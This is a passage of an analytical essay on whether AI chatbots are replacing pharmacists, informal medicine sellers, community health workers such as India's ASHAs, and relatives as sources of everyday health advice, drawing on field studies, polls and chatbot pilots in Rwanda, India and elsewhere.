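# Chatbots in place of pharmacists, community health workers and relatives as sources of everyday advice

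## The people who gave everyday health advice before chatbots

Everyday health advice is guidance about ordinary complaints, such as a fever, a rash or a bad back, from someone other than a doctor. In much of the world, people get it from intermediaries, who pass on some of what experts know. An intermediary may be a medicine seller, a village practitioner without a degree, a health worker who visits homes, or an aunt who used to be a nurse. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, many people have asked chatbots the same questions. Whether they are better off depends a good deal on who advised them before.

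### Drug sellers and informal providers

A drug seller is anyone who sells medicines over a counter and advises on them, from a licensed pharmacist in a city to an unlicensed shopkeeper. Researchers have closely studied Nigeria's patent and proprietary medicine vendors, shopkeepers who need no pharmacy training and may legally sell packaged over-the-counter medicines but not antibiotics or other prescription drugs. *Care-seeking at patent and proprietary medicine vendors in Nigeria* (Prach, Treleaven and colleagues, 2015) estimates that there are about 200,000 of these vendors and that they receive up to 55% of first visits for illness in children under five.

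The figure of 200,000 is doubtful. For *The role of drug vendors in improving basic health-care services in Nigeria* (2016), Liu, Prach and colleagues sent fieldworkers to list every medicine shop they could find in 16 of the country's 36 states. They found 20,642, or about 24 for every 100,000 people. At that density, Nigeria's population of roughly 170 million at the time would have had about 40,000 shops. The fieldworkers surely missed some, and most shops have more than one person serving, but these factors seem unlikely to raise the total to 200,000, and Liu and colleagues say that no reliable national estimate exists. Their comparison with clinics is more useful. The southern states they covered had 31 medicine shops and 24 health facilities of all kinds per 100,000 people.

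Most vendors learn the trade as apprentices to an older vendor, and the customary minimum education is primary school. In the census, 65% of the people in charge of shops had no medical training, though the rest included over 2,500 nurses and midwives and 226 doctors. Only 13% of the shops had registered with the Pharmacist Council, the official regulator, while 81% had joined the vendors' trade association. Other, more informal sellers work outside these shops. *Logics of acquiring medicines from informal retailers in four African countries* (2025) describes visits to two sellers in a car park outside Abuja, one of whom kept antibiotics and painkillers stacked in a large cupboard.

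*Improving childhood malaria treatment and referral practices by training patent medicine vendors* (2009) lists longer opening hours, shorter waits and no separate fee for advice among the reasons people prefer drug shops. Because vendors live on their sales, they earn nothing when they send customers to a clinic without selling them anything.

A fair amount of what surveys record as care from a drug seller is closer to an ordinary purchase. Surveyors working with Prach and colleagues spent a day in each of 250 shops and interviewed 2,359 customers who had bought medicine. The customer and the vendor discussed the illness in 41% of cases. The vendor examined the sick person in 7%, even though looking at the person's eyes counted as an examination. Nearly half the customers said that they, a relative or a friend had chosen the drug. When the patient was a child, the child was in the shop only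 a third of the time.

An informal provider treats patients for a living without a recognised medical qualification. The best figures come from India. *The impact of training informal health care providers in India* (Das, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2016) reports that informal providers handle between 54% of primary care visits in rural West Bengal and 75% in states such as Rajasthan and Madhya Pradesh. The roughly 200 West Bengal villages in its training trial had 30 informal providers for every public-sector doctor. An earlier census counted over 107,000 informal providers in the state's rural areas. Scaling that count up to the whole country gives 1.6 million, compared with just under a million doctors with a medical degree. The 1.6 million figure is only a rough estimate, because it assumes that the rest of India resembles West Bengal and the counts are more than ten years old. In Bangladesh,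 *Exploring the roles of informal healthcare providers in urban settings* (2026) reports that 87% of all healthcare providers are informal, but that category also includes birth attendants, bonesetters and faith healers.

The 304 providers who joined the West Bengal trial were nearly all men, aged 40 on average, with 13 years in practice. Three quarters had no formal training, and the rest held certificates that have little legal weight but impress patients. Some providers charge a fee, while others sell medicines at a mark-up instead. Fees and mark-ups together came to between 47 and 73 rupees a visit, depending on whether the figure came from observers or the providers' own diaries. Das and colleagues also sent standardised patients, who are trained actors posing as patients. Their visits to providers who had not taken the course lasted 3.3 minutes on average and ended with 2.2 medicines.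 These providers saw only eight to eleven patients a day, so the number of patients doesn't explain why the visits were so short.

Indian law bars informal health providers from practising, and the Indian Medical Association has opposed efforts to train them. Abhijit Banerjee, an economist who worked on a trial of such training, defended it to MIT News: "These people exist, so the question is: What do you do about it?"

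### Community health workers

A community health worker is a local person with short training who gives basic care and advice, often by visiting homes. *Factors Influencing Community Members' Perception of Primary Health Care Services* (Ahmed, Dahal and colleagues, 2026) traces the role to Ding Xian in China in the 1920s. The idea spread widely after 1978, when the Alma-Ata Declaration committed its signatories to health care close to where people live and work. Under the World Health Organization's definition, which the paper quotes, the community chooses these workers and they are "answerable to the communities for their activities", a duty that drug sellers do not have to their customers.

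India's community health workers include Accredited Social Health Activists (ASHAs), women recruited from the villages they serve. India had more than 1.04 million ASHAs, according to a September 2026 government factsheet reported in IANS's *Over 10.40 lakh ASHAs, 10.58 lakh Anganwadi workers strengthening rural institutions* (2026). They encourage vaccination, help pregnant women and new mothers get care, hand out contraceptives and some medicines, and counsel families on nutrition and child health. They get only two to four weeks of training for this wide range of work, though many have since gained long experience.

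Governments pay ASHAs a modest fixed sum, which differs by state, plus payments for particular tasks. In Delhi, each ASHA generally looks after about 400 families, or 2,000 people. The Pioneer's *Monthly incentive for ASHA workers hiked to Rs 6,000* (2026) reports that Delhi doubled its monthly amount from 3,000 rupees in September, and Webindia123's *Karnataka Govt to increase honorarium of ASHA workers by Rs 2,000* (2026) reports a rise in Karnataka from 1 January. The task payments can influence the advice ASHAs give. For instance, they receive money for each client they counsel and motivate towards sterilisation, so they have a financial interest in recommending it, much as the drug seller has in making a sale.

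The advice ASHAs give is harder to study than their official duties. Sehgal, Rai and colleagues (2026) had a colleague telephone 20 ASHAs in rural Rajasthan, posing as a woman who wanted family-planning advice and raising worries about her family or her household work. The ASHAs often returned to the health risks, denied that the worry was well founded, promised unspecified help, or listed contraceptive methods with little explanation. Fewer replies addressed the worry or left the decision to the caller. A single call from a stranger is a hard test for people whose job depends on repeated visits to neighbours, and in interviews the same women described practices that take many visits. Across the 30 studies that Ahmed and colleagues reviewed, people's opinions of their health workers depended on trust, confidentiality and whether the worker came from the same community, as well as on the quality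 of care.

### Relatives who know something about medicine

Relatives are the third kind of adviser, and nobody has counted how many give health advice. The adviser may be a grandmother who raised six children, a cousin who works in a pharmacy, or a brother who has had the same complaint. *Systematic review of lay consultation in symptoms and illness experiences* covers informal urban settlements in poorer countries, and family members gave advice in all but one of the studies it included. In one of those studies, people usually went to their nuclear family first and trusted it more with illnesses that carry a stigma.

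Relatives give advice for free, or in the expectation that the favour will be returned one day, and they rely on what they have picked up in life. In *The Lay Referral System*, the sociologist Howard Becker describes his own father, who read medical articles in the Reader's Digest, questioned the doctors he knew, and treated friends and relatives with pills from a pharmacist friend. *Women's interpretation of and responses to potential gynaecological cancer symptoms*, a UK interview study, describes a more ordinary case in which a woman mentions a symptom to her mother, who immediately says it is cystitis. The daughter doubts it, but thinks a mother and a sister are always worth asking because such things run in families. The mother's guess may well be wrong, but she already knows the family's medical history.

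Advice from relatives and friends can also do harm. Onuegbu, Harlock and Griffiths (2024), in *Navigating the Lay Referral System for Treatment‐Seeking Decisions During Illness*, interviewed 30 adults in two Nigerian slums and found that relatives and friends prompted some people to seek care in time and gave others unhelpful advice. Most of those interviewed asked only a few people they trusted, and people did not want their neighbours to know about their illnesses.

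### Lay referral, and the three sectors of care

*Patients' Views of Medical Practice* (Freidson, 1961) drew on interviews with patients in the Bronx, New York, to trace how a complaint may reach a doctor. People first diagnose themselves, then talk the problem over at home, then try a remedy, and may go on to friends and relatives. Each person consulted can offer an opinion or refer them to someone thought to know more. Freidson called this network, together with its members' shared beliefs about illness, the lay referral system, a term sociologists have used since about 1960. One man in the interviews had a "cold" that came back three years running. His wife insisted it was an allergy and his uncle, a physician, agreed, but a doctor friend laughed at the idea. Another doctor diagnosed hay fever in the third year. Patients also go back to their friends after seeing a doctor to discuss what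 the doctor said.

Arthur Kleinman, Leon Eisenberg and Byron Good (1978), in *Culture, Illness, and Care*, divided health care into a popular sector (the sick person, their family and community), a folk sector (healers who are not professionals) and a professional sector (organised medicine). They estimated that 70% to 90% of the sickness people notice in themselves never reaches the formal system. They calculated that if people handle 90% of illness without professionals, moving about a tenth of those cases to clinics would nearly double the clinics' work. The estimate is old and imprecise, but newer surveys fit the general picture. Kanougiya, Bhaskarpandi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-medication among older adults in rural India*, found that 41.7% of 520 people aged 55 and over in five Tamil Nadu villages had treated themselves without a doctor in the previous three months.

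The advisers described above have ties to more than one sector. A village practitioner who hands out antibiotics belongs to the folk sector but uses the professional sector's drugs. An ASHA is trained by the health system but belongs to the popular sector as a neighbor of the people she advises.

### Chatbots, and three terms for what they replace

A chatbot such as ChatGPT or DeepSeek runs on a large language model, which has learned from a vast body of text to produce likely continuations of whatever a person writes. Most people reach one through a website or a phone app. Some chatbots answer inside WhatsApp, where people message them like any other contact, and many accept spoken questions and reply aloud, which helps people who read with difficulty. Using a chatbot requires a phone and a connection. Before ChatGPT existed, Onuegbu and colleagues surveyed people in the two Nigerian slums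 and found that 95% had never looked for health advice on the internet. Lack of smart devices was one reason.

Suppose a two-year-old in a small town has a fever and a cough at ten at night. The clinic has closed, but the corner medicine shop is still open, the community health worker lives a few streets away, and the parent's sister, a former nursing assistant, would answer the phone. The parent describes the child's symptoms to a chatbot instead.

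The forgone alternative is what the parent would have done that night without a chatbot, whether going to the shop, phoning the sister, or giving the child something from the cupboard and waiting for morning. The chatbot is a substitute if the parent asks it instead of the person they would otherwise have asked, such as the seller at the shop. It is a supplement if the parent asks it and also phones the sister, or if the parent goes to the shop and the seller types in the question. If the parent would simply have waited, the chatbot is neither, because the parent would not have asked anyone.

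These distinctions matter because the same answer can be better or worse than the help it replaces. Suppose the chatbot explains how to count the child's breaths and at what rate to leave for the hospital. That is very likely an improvement for a parent who would have bought cough syrup from a seller who never saw the child. It may well be worse for a parent whose sister would have come over, looked at the child and driven them both to the hospital. If the parent would have waited until morning, the answer could save the child, or it could do harm if the parent miscounts and feels reassured.

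What people would do without a chatbot also varies from place to place. When a baby had a temperature and seemed to be in pain, none of the Bronx parents Freidson interviewed asked around among friends or relatives first; they called the doctor. In the Nigerian shops, two thirds of customers, across all ages and complaints, had waited two days or more before coming in, and fewer than one in twelve had a diagnosis from anyone with formal training. Even for one parent on one night, a chatbot may replace the seller's advice but add to a sister's.

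A chatbot company's records include the question a parent typed, but not whether the parent would otherwise have walked to the shop. To estimate this, researchers have to either ask parents what they would have done, and accept a guess, or compare them with similar parents who had no chatbot.

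## Three views on whether chatbots should take over this advice

People who argue about health chatbots usually compare them with one alternative, and much of their disagreement comes from choosing different ones. OpenAI and GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to people in extreme poverty, picture someone with nobody to ask at that hour, and they want that person to have a chatbot. Researchers who study community health workers picture a worker who knows the family and will come back next week, and they worry about losing her. PATH (a global health nonprofit), Khushi Baby (an Indian nonprofit that builds digital tools for community health workers called ASHAs) and Microsoft Research also picture a community health worker, but one who has too little training and a supervisor too busy to answer her, and they would give her the chatbot.

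### Asking the chatbot first

In *mHealth-Innovate (21) Why are health workers using their mobile phones informally?*, Neil Pakenham-Walsh (2025) recalls seeing a child in rural Peru in 1987, minutes after she had died. Her parents had treated her diarrhoea by withholding fluids, which is very dangerous because diarrhoea kills mainly through dehydration. Pakenham-Walsh now coordinates Healthcare Information For All (HIFA), an online network with 20,000 members in 180 countries. He later learned that many people around the world believe fluids should be withheld, and he expects chatbots to be a "game changer" because they can correct this belief.

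His argument doesn't depend on chatbots being perfect. In *Chat GPT (5) Does Chat GPT provide reliable healthcare information?* (2025), he predicts that their answers to basic questions will be more reliable than a Google search, which mixes good and bad pages and leaves the reader to tell them apart. Three days later, in *Chat GPT (21) Does ChatGPT provide reliable healthcare information?* (2025), he wrote that he was "still waiting to learn about gross examples" of misinformation from chatbots. In *ChatGPT (39) Differentiating reliable information from misinformation (11)*, he describes a small test of whether ChatGPT would tell him what he wanted to hear. He asked it to confirm that he could treat a child's diarrhoea by withholding fluids, and it gave him the correct advice instead. By September 2025, in HIFA's *WHO/UNICEF* (2025) thread, he was predicting that most of the world's population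 would trust AI to guide their health decisions within a very few years.

Diarrhoea is about the best example Pakenham-Walsh could have chosen. The right answer is short, nearly the same everywhere, and in the standard textbooks, and relatives often get it wrong. But the parents in Peru thought they already knew what to do, and a chatbot can only correct people who ask. He replies that checking with a chatbot will become "second nature". That may well happen, but it is a prediction about people's habits, and accurate answers don't guarantee it.

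OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) bases its case on distance and opening hours, mostly in the United States. It counts messages from "hospital deserts", places more than 30 minutes' drive from a general hospital, and reports that seven in ten health conversations take place outside clinic hours, which it sets at 8am to 5pm. Those hours leave out 15 of every 24, so questions spread evenly over day and night would already put the share at 63%, but because people sleep, there is probably a real tilt towards the evening. OpenAI concedes that AI "will not, on its own, reopen a shuttered hospital", and claims only that it can help people interpret information, prepare for appointments and get round gaps in care.

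OpenAI sells the product, and the cases it describes are ones that went well. In one, a woman in Indonesia suddenly lost vision in one eye, and her family put it down to tiredness. Her daughter, Ayrin Santoso, a tax professional in San Francisco, typed the symptoms and the advice so far into ChatGPT. The reply raised the possibility of a hypertensive crisis (dangerously high blood pressure) and a stroke. The mother's blood pressure reading supported this, and she went to hospital. She has since recovered 95% of the vision in that eye. The case reflects well on ChatGPT, but it also depended on a daughter who looked beyond the family's explanation and consulted the chatbot for her mother.

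Many charities that offer chatbots in poor countries limit them to one subject, such as farming, but GiveDirectly argues for letting people ask about anything. In rural Rwanda, it offered people who were receiving cash transfers of about $1,000 a ChatGPT-based chatbot on WhatsApp with no limit on subject. As with cash, its reasoning is that "people living in poverty know what they need better than anyone else". In *The robots work at night* (2026), its staff explain that clinics and business advisers may be far away, expensive or missing altogether, and that support programmes run by day, when people are in the fields. Staff also think that people trust the chatbot partly because it isn't human. In a close-knit village, asking a personal question can expose someone to criticism, pressure or a scam. Better clinics and more health workers would make help easier to reach, but they wouldn't solve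 this problem, because the health worker is usually a neighbour.

Privacy is limited, because GiveDirectly's staff may review conversations with names removed, as the charity tells recipients when they enrol. On self-harm, abuse and other dangerous subjects, the chatbot directs people to a call centre, whose staff also monitor messages and can contact the person. Even the leading example of unrestricted access therefore has some restrictions and human supervision, which seems wise.

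GiveDirectly also plans to compare cash alone with cash plus the chatbot, and says it won't expand the scheme unless economic outcomes improve. Its staff write that "People like it" is not enough. Few organisations commit to a test like this, but a rise in income would show very little about whether a mother got good advice on her child's cough.

Readers of GiveDirectly's *What 21,000 WhatsApp messages reveal about AI utility in extreme poverty contexts*, a post on a forum for people interested in effective charity, raised other objections. One asked Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, a recipient's question about which business makes quick profits, and its first suggestion was poultry farming. He pointed out that chickens could be a serious liability for someone who can't treat their diseases or protect them from thieves. Another reader suggested that a few people answering phones in Kigali, the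 capital, might be able to handle questions such as where the nearest health centre is, possibly at surprisingly little cost.

The most awkward result so far for health advice comes from a trial that the University of Oxford (2026) announced in February. Members of the public worked through medical scenarios, and those who used chatbots made no better decisions than those who used whatever sources they liked. Pakenham-Walsh (2026), in *BBC*, objected that the press had exaggerated the danger, but he also reported that the chatbot users were worse at identifying the relevant conditions. However, the comparison group could use a search engine, and a parent whose only other source is a drug seller may gain more from a chatbot.

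The shortfalls that GiveDirectly itself reports are harder to dismiss. Chatbots handle Kinyarwanda, Rwanda's national language, inconsistently. Voice messages, which people with little schooling depend on, are slow and unreliable. The models also have much more information about Kigali than about the villages. If these gaps persist, chatbots will work worst where people have the fewest alternatives.

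### The work a chatbot leaves undone

ASHAs may also have to report for duty at any hour, including at night, according to *Invisible Work in Two Frontline Health Contexts* (Ming, Kamath and colleagues, 2022), which draws on interviews with 15 ASHAs in Uttar Pradesh and 13 home health aides in New York City. The paper uses "invisible work" for labour that employers and patients don't notice, value or pay for. This includes doing jobs outside a worker's hours or role, finding and sharing information, and managing relationships, such as by keeping a calm face with a difficult patient.

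Researchers have found much the same in other parts of India. *Beyond Core Duties* (2025), which draws on three months of observation and 25 interviews in Punjab, describes secondary responsibilities and supplementary work that ASHAs do on top of their official duties. *The Invisible Work of Maintenance in Community Health*, by Verdezoto, Bagalkot and colleagues, examines pregnancy care in Karnataka and describes work that keeps a patchy health system running. Bot Populi's *When care work becomes data work* follows ASHAs in Kashmir, where a worker "listens to worries that are never written anywhere" and a completed visit doesn't count until an app has synchronised.

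Defenders of intermediaries argue that practical help is often what matters, because people turn down good advice for reasons other than ignorance. The best example comes from the Rajasthan interviews by Sehgal and colleagues. Women there often hesitate over sterilisation because nobody else will cook and look after the children while they recover. One ASHA told a woman, "If you get the operation done, I will make roti for you." A chatbot can explain the operation well, but it can't cook for her family. Another ASHA said that when a woman refuses her advice, she keeps thinking about it and goes back with a different approach. Communication researchers call the opposite assumption, that people who resist advice simply need more facts, the information deficit model.

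Peters, Espinoza and colleagues (2025), in *Towards culturally-appropriate conversational AI for health in the majority world*, asked Latin Americans what chatbots might add to health care and what they might damage. They held eight workshops with 108 people in May and June 2024, six in Peru and Argentina and two with migrants in London and Cardiff. Except in a mixed pilot in London, professionals and lay people met separately, so that patients wouldn't feel shy in front of doctors and staff could speak frankly. The professionals included doctors, psychologists, community health workers and AI specialists.

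Each workshop took five hours. Small groups first looked at line drawings of people talking and made up a story about the health problem in the scene, which let them draw on their own lives without disclosing anything. Over lunch, the researchers turned a character from each group's story into a chatbot using OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, a weak model by today's standards. The groups then talked to it and discussed what a health chatbot should and shouldn't do.

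A professional in Huancayo, a city in the Peruvian Andes, feared that technicians would no longer need to talk to patients and their families, and said, "we don't want it to turn out that way". Patients may choose to ask a chatbot instead, but if a clinic stops making time for conversation because they can, it takes that choice away, even from people without phones. Only six professionals attended in Huancayo, and they were describing a fear, not something that had happened to them.

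The workshops also showed how much illness involves the family. A woman in Lima said that clinic staff ask older people who arrive alone, "Don't you have children?", and may not attend to them. Peters and colleagues conclude that patient and family often act as one unit, so a chatbot that talks to one person at a time is a poor fit. But lay people in Huancayo also described families as obstacles, with husbands and in-laws who don't let women go to the doctor and older relatives who see no need to give birth in a health centre. A professional in Córdoba, Argentina, thought chatbots had one clear advantage: "Patients tell the truth to computers. To us, not always."

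Public health writers also warn about triage, the sorting of patients by urgency. Joseph, Jose and Jose (2025), in *The generative illusion*, write that chatbots have begun to act as "de facto triage systems" in poorer countries, where they are free, fast and available in many languages. They accept that chatbots can give accurate information when people supply enough context, but object that accurate advice may be useless, as when a chatbot recommends an MRI scan for a headache to someone in a village with no scanner. They also note that medical ethics bind doctors and nurses but not the engineers who build chatbots. *The risks of AI-generated health advice* (2026), an editorial in the Lancet journal eClinicalMedicine, cites a safety evaluation in which ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's product for health questions, often failed to recognise emergencies. Rebecca Payne, a doctor who worked on the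 University of Oxford trial, said, "AI just isn't ready to take on the role of the physician."

Most of the people in the previous section would have asked a shopkeeper, so physicians are the wrong comparison for them. Similarly, the research on unseen work covers ASHAs but offers no reason to think that medicine sellers do the same kind of invisible work. *Designing Medical Chatbots where Accuracy and Acceptability are in Conflict* (2026), a study in urban India, warns that chatbots may erode trust in local providers. Whether this would be a loss depends on the provider.

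ASHAs don't always work the way the argument for them assumes. When an actor playing a villager asked how long she would need to rest after sterilisation, the ASHAs' estimates ranged from eight days to two months, and none said they were unsure. Sehgal and colleagues also cite a study in Bihar in which ASHAs blamed refusals on family pressure but proposed to answer them with more health facts, which a chatbot can also provide.

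### Giving the chatbot to the adviser

*ASHABot* (Ramjee, Chhokar and colleagues, 2024) describes a chatbot that Microsoft Research and Khushi Baby built for ASHAs to use on WhatsApp. An ASHA types or speaks a question in Hindi. The chatbot searches documents that doctors have chosen, including government guidelines and ASHA handbooks, and GPT-4, an OpenAI model, writes an answer from the results. If the documents contain no answer, the chatbot tells the ASHA and sends the question to several auxiliary nurse-midwives, the ASHAs' supervisors, who have 18 months of training. When at least three of them agree, the ASHA gets their answer, and doctors decide whether to add it to the documents.

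The case for this arrangement combines arguments from the other two. ASHAs stay in charge of the relationship with the household, and they get what GiveDirectly wants for villagers, which is an answer at any hour and a place to ask without embarrassment. Some ASHAs had stopped asking their supervisors questions because they had been scolded for not knowing basic things, and one supervisor complained in her own interview about "silly questions". Ramjee and colleagues say that such chatbots should be "a supplement, and not a replacement, for their supervisors", so they want to keep the supervisors as well as the ASHAs.

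Community health workers in Rwanda diagnose common complaints by going through a fixed list of questions, and they can miss whatever the list leaves out. PATH's *New study examines how generative AI can assist community health workers* (2025) explains that some urgent cases therefore reach a clinic too late, while other patients go there unnecessarily. PATH and the Rwandan government's health agency are testing a tool that uses a phone to record the conversation between worker and patient, transcribes it, and suggests a diagnosis, a treatment plan and whether to refer the patient. In the first trial the workers didn't see these suggestions, because PATH wanted experts to judge them first. Bilal Mateen, PATH's chief AI officer, called this "deliberate progress" in a "high-risk, high-reward" setting. A few months later, GiveDirectly let villagers in Rwanda ask a chatbot almost anything.

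Staff of Khushi Baby and Microsoft Research also worked with Sehgal and colleagues on a more cautious use, a chatbot that plays a reluctant villager so that ASHAs can practise difficult conversations. They recommend using it only for practice. Several ASHAs suggested other uses, such as playing its audio to families who wouldn't agree. Because ASHAs receive payments for sterilisation, giving them persuasive audio isn't obviously good for clients.

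David Chandler, who runs a British charity for people with psoriasis, wants AI to be an adjunct to information that people have written. Chandler (2026), in *BBC*, compares it to satellite navigation, which helps a driver who still watches the road and knows when to ignore it. He had patients in mind as well as professionals, but the comparison suits this approach. Health workers, however, may not ignore AI often enough. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) summarises earlier studies, which found that some health workers defer to AI and discount their own expertise, and that they value its answers for the authority these lend to their advice. Most of the ASHAs whom Ramjee and colleagues interviewed came to rely on the chatbot without checking. Their supervisors, who were supposed to be the safeguard, seldom replied in time to be of use.

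A chatbot can change an adviser's work even when the adviser is the one using it. In one case from that study, an ASHA mixed up two babies in a crowded vaccination session and gave each the other's vaccine. She asked the chatbot, which told her that she could give the missed doses the following month, and she relaxed. Otherwise, she said, she would have gone back to both homes again and again to make sure the babies were all right. The chatbot may have saved her some needless trips, but it also replaced the follow-up that defenders of intermediaries value most.

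Chatbots also face more basic obstacles. Devex's *Can AI help lighten the load for community health workers?* quotes Saida Shisia Odour, who supervises community health workers in Kenya, telling a panel that "in remote areas there is no power". And some poor advice has causes other than ignorance. In the telephone test in Rajasthan, one ASHA twice told the caller that getting pregnant again with a nine-month-old baby would do no harm, but she explained the risks correctly when interviewed afterwards. Researchers call this a know-do gap, the difference between what a provider says should be done and what the provider does with a patient. A chatbot that supplies knowledge wouldn't obviously have helped her. It also wouldn't give a medicine seller any new reason to send a customer to a clinic instead of making a sale.

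### Five questions on which they part

1. Whom do chatbots displace? GiveDirectly's argument is at its strongest if the person would otherwise have asked nobody. It is much weaker if the person would have told the ASHA on her next visit.

2. Whose advice is better? Payne measures chatbots against physicians, and Pakenham-Walsh measures them against Google and folk belief. Neither comparison covers the seller at the corner shop. It also matters who is typing, since a doctor who tests a chatbot will describe symptoms better than a frightened parent.

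3. Who knows the person asking? An ASHA may remember that a woman's last birth went badly. The same woman may keep her next problem from the ASHA because they are neighbours. So the value of being known depends on how much of this knowledge advisers use, and on how many questions people hold back from them.

4. Who answers for mistakes, and who checks afterwards? A pharmacist has a licence to lose and an ASHA has to go on living in the village. Many drug sellers have no licence, and it isn't clear how often any of these advisers go back to see whether the advice worked. GiveDirectly has a call centre, but a parent who uses an ordinary chatbot at home will not usually get a call the next day about the fever.

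5. Does equipping the adviser work? The chatbot would have to change what health workers do with patients as well as what they know, and it would have to reach the shopkeepers and village practitioners whom so many people ask. If it did both, families could get better information from someone they already trust. If the advisers simply read out what is on the screen, families would get the chatbot's answer second-hand.

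## How many people are switching, and whom they stop asking

Pollsters have measured whether people use chatbots for health, whether they ask a chatbot first, and whether they ask one instead of someone else. The figures for any use are the largest, but they are the least useful for working out whom people have stopped asking. They include people who haven't dropped an adviser, such as a woman who asks ChatGPT to explain the diagnosis her doctor gave her that morning.

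### Using a chatbot, asking it first, and asking it instead

Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* reports that 34% of American adults say they ever use a chatbot for at least one of eight health reasons. The survey covered 3,488 adults in June 2026. A quarter of all adults use a chatbot to work out what is causing symptoms, a question they might otherwise take to a pharmacist or a relative. But 22% use one to learn more about a doctor's diagnosis and 20% to understand lab results, and most of those people have presumably seen a professional already.

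Pew also found that 18% of adults use chatbots for health information they are uncomfortable talking about. Many of them may never have confided in anyone about these topics, so this figure doesn't measure how many people have stopped confiding in someone.

Use is highest among Americans who probably have the most people to ask. In Pew's survey, 48% of upper-income adults used chatbots for health, compared with 28% of lower-income adults, and college graduates were nearly twice as likely to use them as people with no education beyond high school. Among adults under 30, 44% used them, compared with 17% of those 65 and over. Pew notes that chatbot use in general varies in similar ways, so these differences may reflect who has taken up the technology more than who lacks advice.

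Few people turn to a chatbot first for health information. YouGov, a polling company, asked 2,494 American adults in July 2026 where they had first turned for health information in the previous three months. 8% said an AI tool, compared with 24% for search engines, 22% for healthcare professionals, and 12% each for health websites and for friends or family. Search engines now show AI-written summaries, so some of the 24% will have read an AI's answer without thinking of it that way. If chatbots mainly replace search engines as the first step, they may displace few conversations with people.

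King's College London's *The use of AI in UK healthcare* (2026) reports that 15% of 2,093 UK adults surveyed online in March had used a chatbot for health advice instead of contacting a GP (a family doctor) or another NHS service. It also reports that 25% had used one in addition to contacting the NHS. Respondents could choose both answers, and doing either once was enough to count.

The researchers at King's describe the 15% as a significant minority who choose AI over their GP, but the reasons people gave only partly support this. Among the 866 respondents who had used AI for health, 39% said they weren't sure their concern was serious enough to contact a GP, and 25% said they were waiting too long for NHS services. Those in the first group might not have made an appointment anyway, and those already on a waiting list were not really choosing AI over a doctor.

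More worryingly, 21% of those 866, or roughly 9% of all the adults surveyed, had decided against seeking professional advice because of something a chatbot told them. But 76% said a chatbot had at some point encouraged them to seek professional advice, so chatbots lead to visits as well as preventing them. King's didn't ask how many visits chatbots had prompted or prevented, so the net effect could be more visits or fewer.

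West Health's *Millions of Americans Now Consult AI* (2026) comes closest to counting lost visits. West Health, a group of nonprofits that works on ageing and healthcare costs, commissioned Gallup to survey 5,660 American adults in late 2025. Among those who had used AI for health in the previous 30 days, 14% said that because of the information or advice they had not seen a provider they otherwise would have seen. The wording is an improvement because it specifies a visit that would otherwise have happened, but respondents still have to guess whether they would have gone.

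West Health's press release equates the 14% with about 14 million Americans, but West Health also estimates that 66 million adults use AI for health, and 14% of 66 million is about 9 million, or under 4% of adults. Differences in the survey questions probably explain much of the gap between that share and the 15% in Britain. King's asked whether people had ever used a chatbot in place of the NHS, while West Health asked recent users about visits they would otherwise have made.

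Some people will have skipped a visit because they learned that their complaint needed no treatment, and 19% of recent users said AI had helped them avoid unnecessary tests or procedures. But 11% said it had recommended something they believed was unsafe. For some people, cost had ruled out a doctor's visit before they turned to AI. Among users earning less than $24,000 a year, 32% had turned to AI because they couldn't pay for a visit, compared with 2% of those earning $180,000 or more.

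An Associated Press story carried by PBS (2026) describes Tiffany Davis, a 42-year-old in Texas who takes weight-loss injections and asks ChatGPT about her symptoms instead of calling her doctor. ChatGPT may well be replacing her doctor for some of these questions, but probably not for all of them. Few patients call a doctor every time they feel slightly unwell, and people will ask a free chatbot questions they would not have asked anyone before.

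### Relatives, and the advisers whom pollsters leave out

Most of these surveys treat the doctor as the person a chatbot might replace. That makes sense in the United States, where healthcare providers are the most common source of health information, according to *Where Do Americans Get Health Information, and What Do They Trust?* (Pasquini, Stocking and colleagues, 2026). But none of the polls above offered a separate answer for a pharmacist or a community health worker. King's came closest with "other NHS service", which some respondents may have taken to include the local pharmacy and others not.

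Some polls do include relatives. In November 2025, Gallup asked US adults which of about a dozen sources they turned to for medical advice, and people could name several (*Four Ways Americans Seek Medical Advice*). A third (33%) named friends or relatives who are medical professionals, about twice the share that named AI (16%). Another 20% named friends or relatives who are not medical professionals. AI was level with social media and just behind books. Gallup has asked the question only once, so the results can't show whether these shares are changing. Repeating it would be more useful than new polls on whether people like chatbots.

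Gallup also grouped respondents by the combinations of sources they used. One group, a quarter of adults, often consulted friends and relatives without medical training, less authoritative websites and AI chatbots, alongside doctors. Their use of both chatbots and relatives is only weak evidence that chatbots supplement relatives rather than replace them. People who like asking questions will ask everybody, and they may ask their relatives less than they used to while still asking more than most people do.

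Some people seem to prefer a chatbot to their own family for certain subjects. In the King's College London survey, 14% of those who had used AI for health listed discomfort about talking to friends or family among their top three reasons, and 10% listed discomfort about talking to a professional. In a YouGov survey, 21% of Americans overall said freedom from judgement was an advantage of AI. The chatbot takes the place of relatives only if these people would once have confided in them. Those who would have kept the problem to themselves, as many people in the Nigerian slums did with their neighbours, gain an adviser.

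### What people ask in poorer countries

Drug sellers and community health workers matter most in poorer countries, and the evidence about chatbots there comes mainly from people who are young, educated and already online. *Public attitudes and practices toward using AI chatbots for healthcare assistance* (Abdelwahed, Abd El-Nasser and colleagues, 2025) reports 12,886 usable responses to a questionnaire that collaborators in 21 Arab countries, some of them rich, shared on social media in May 2024. Among the 9,337 respondents who had heard of chatbots, 26.4% had used one for health, which is 19% of all respondents. Half the respondents were 24 or younger, and 40% worked in or studied health care. The survey is badly out of date as an estimate of current use.

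Of the users, 55% had asked a chatbot about taking medicines without consulting a physician. They still need to get the medicine from somewhere, so they may buy it from a drug seller without asking the seller for advice. How much advice they lose depends on how much the seller used to give. In the Nigerian shops described earlier, more often than not there was no conversation about the illness for a chatbot to replace.

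Unlike surveys, conversation records don't depend on people's memory or on what they understand by "health advice". Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, paid 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan to upload their entire ChatGPT histories, after a program on each person's computer had removed names and contact details. They collected 202,590 conversations from December 2022 to February 2026. Software grouped similar conversations into 36 to 53 topics for each country, and the researchers reviewed the topic labels.

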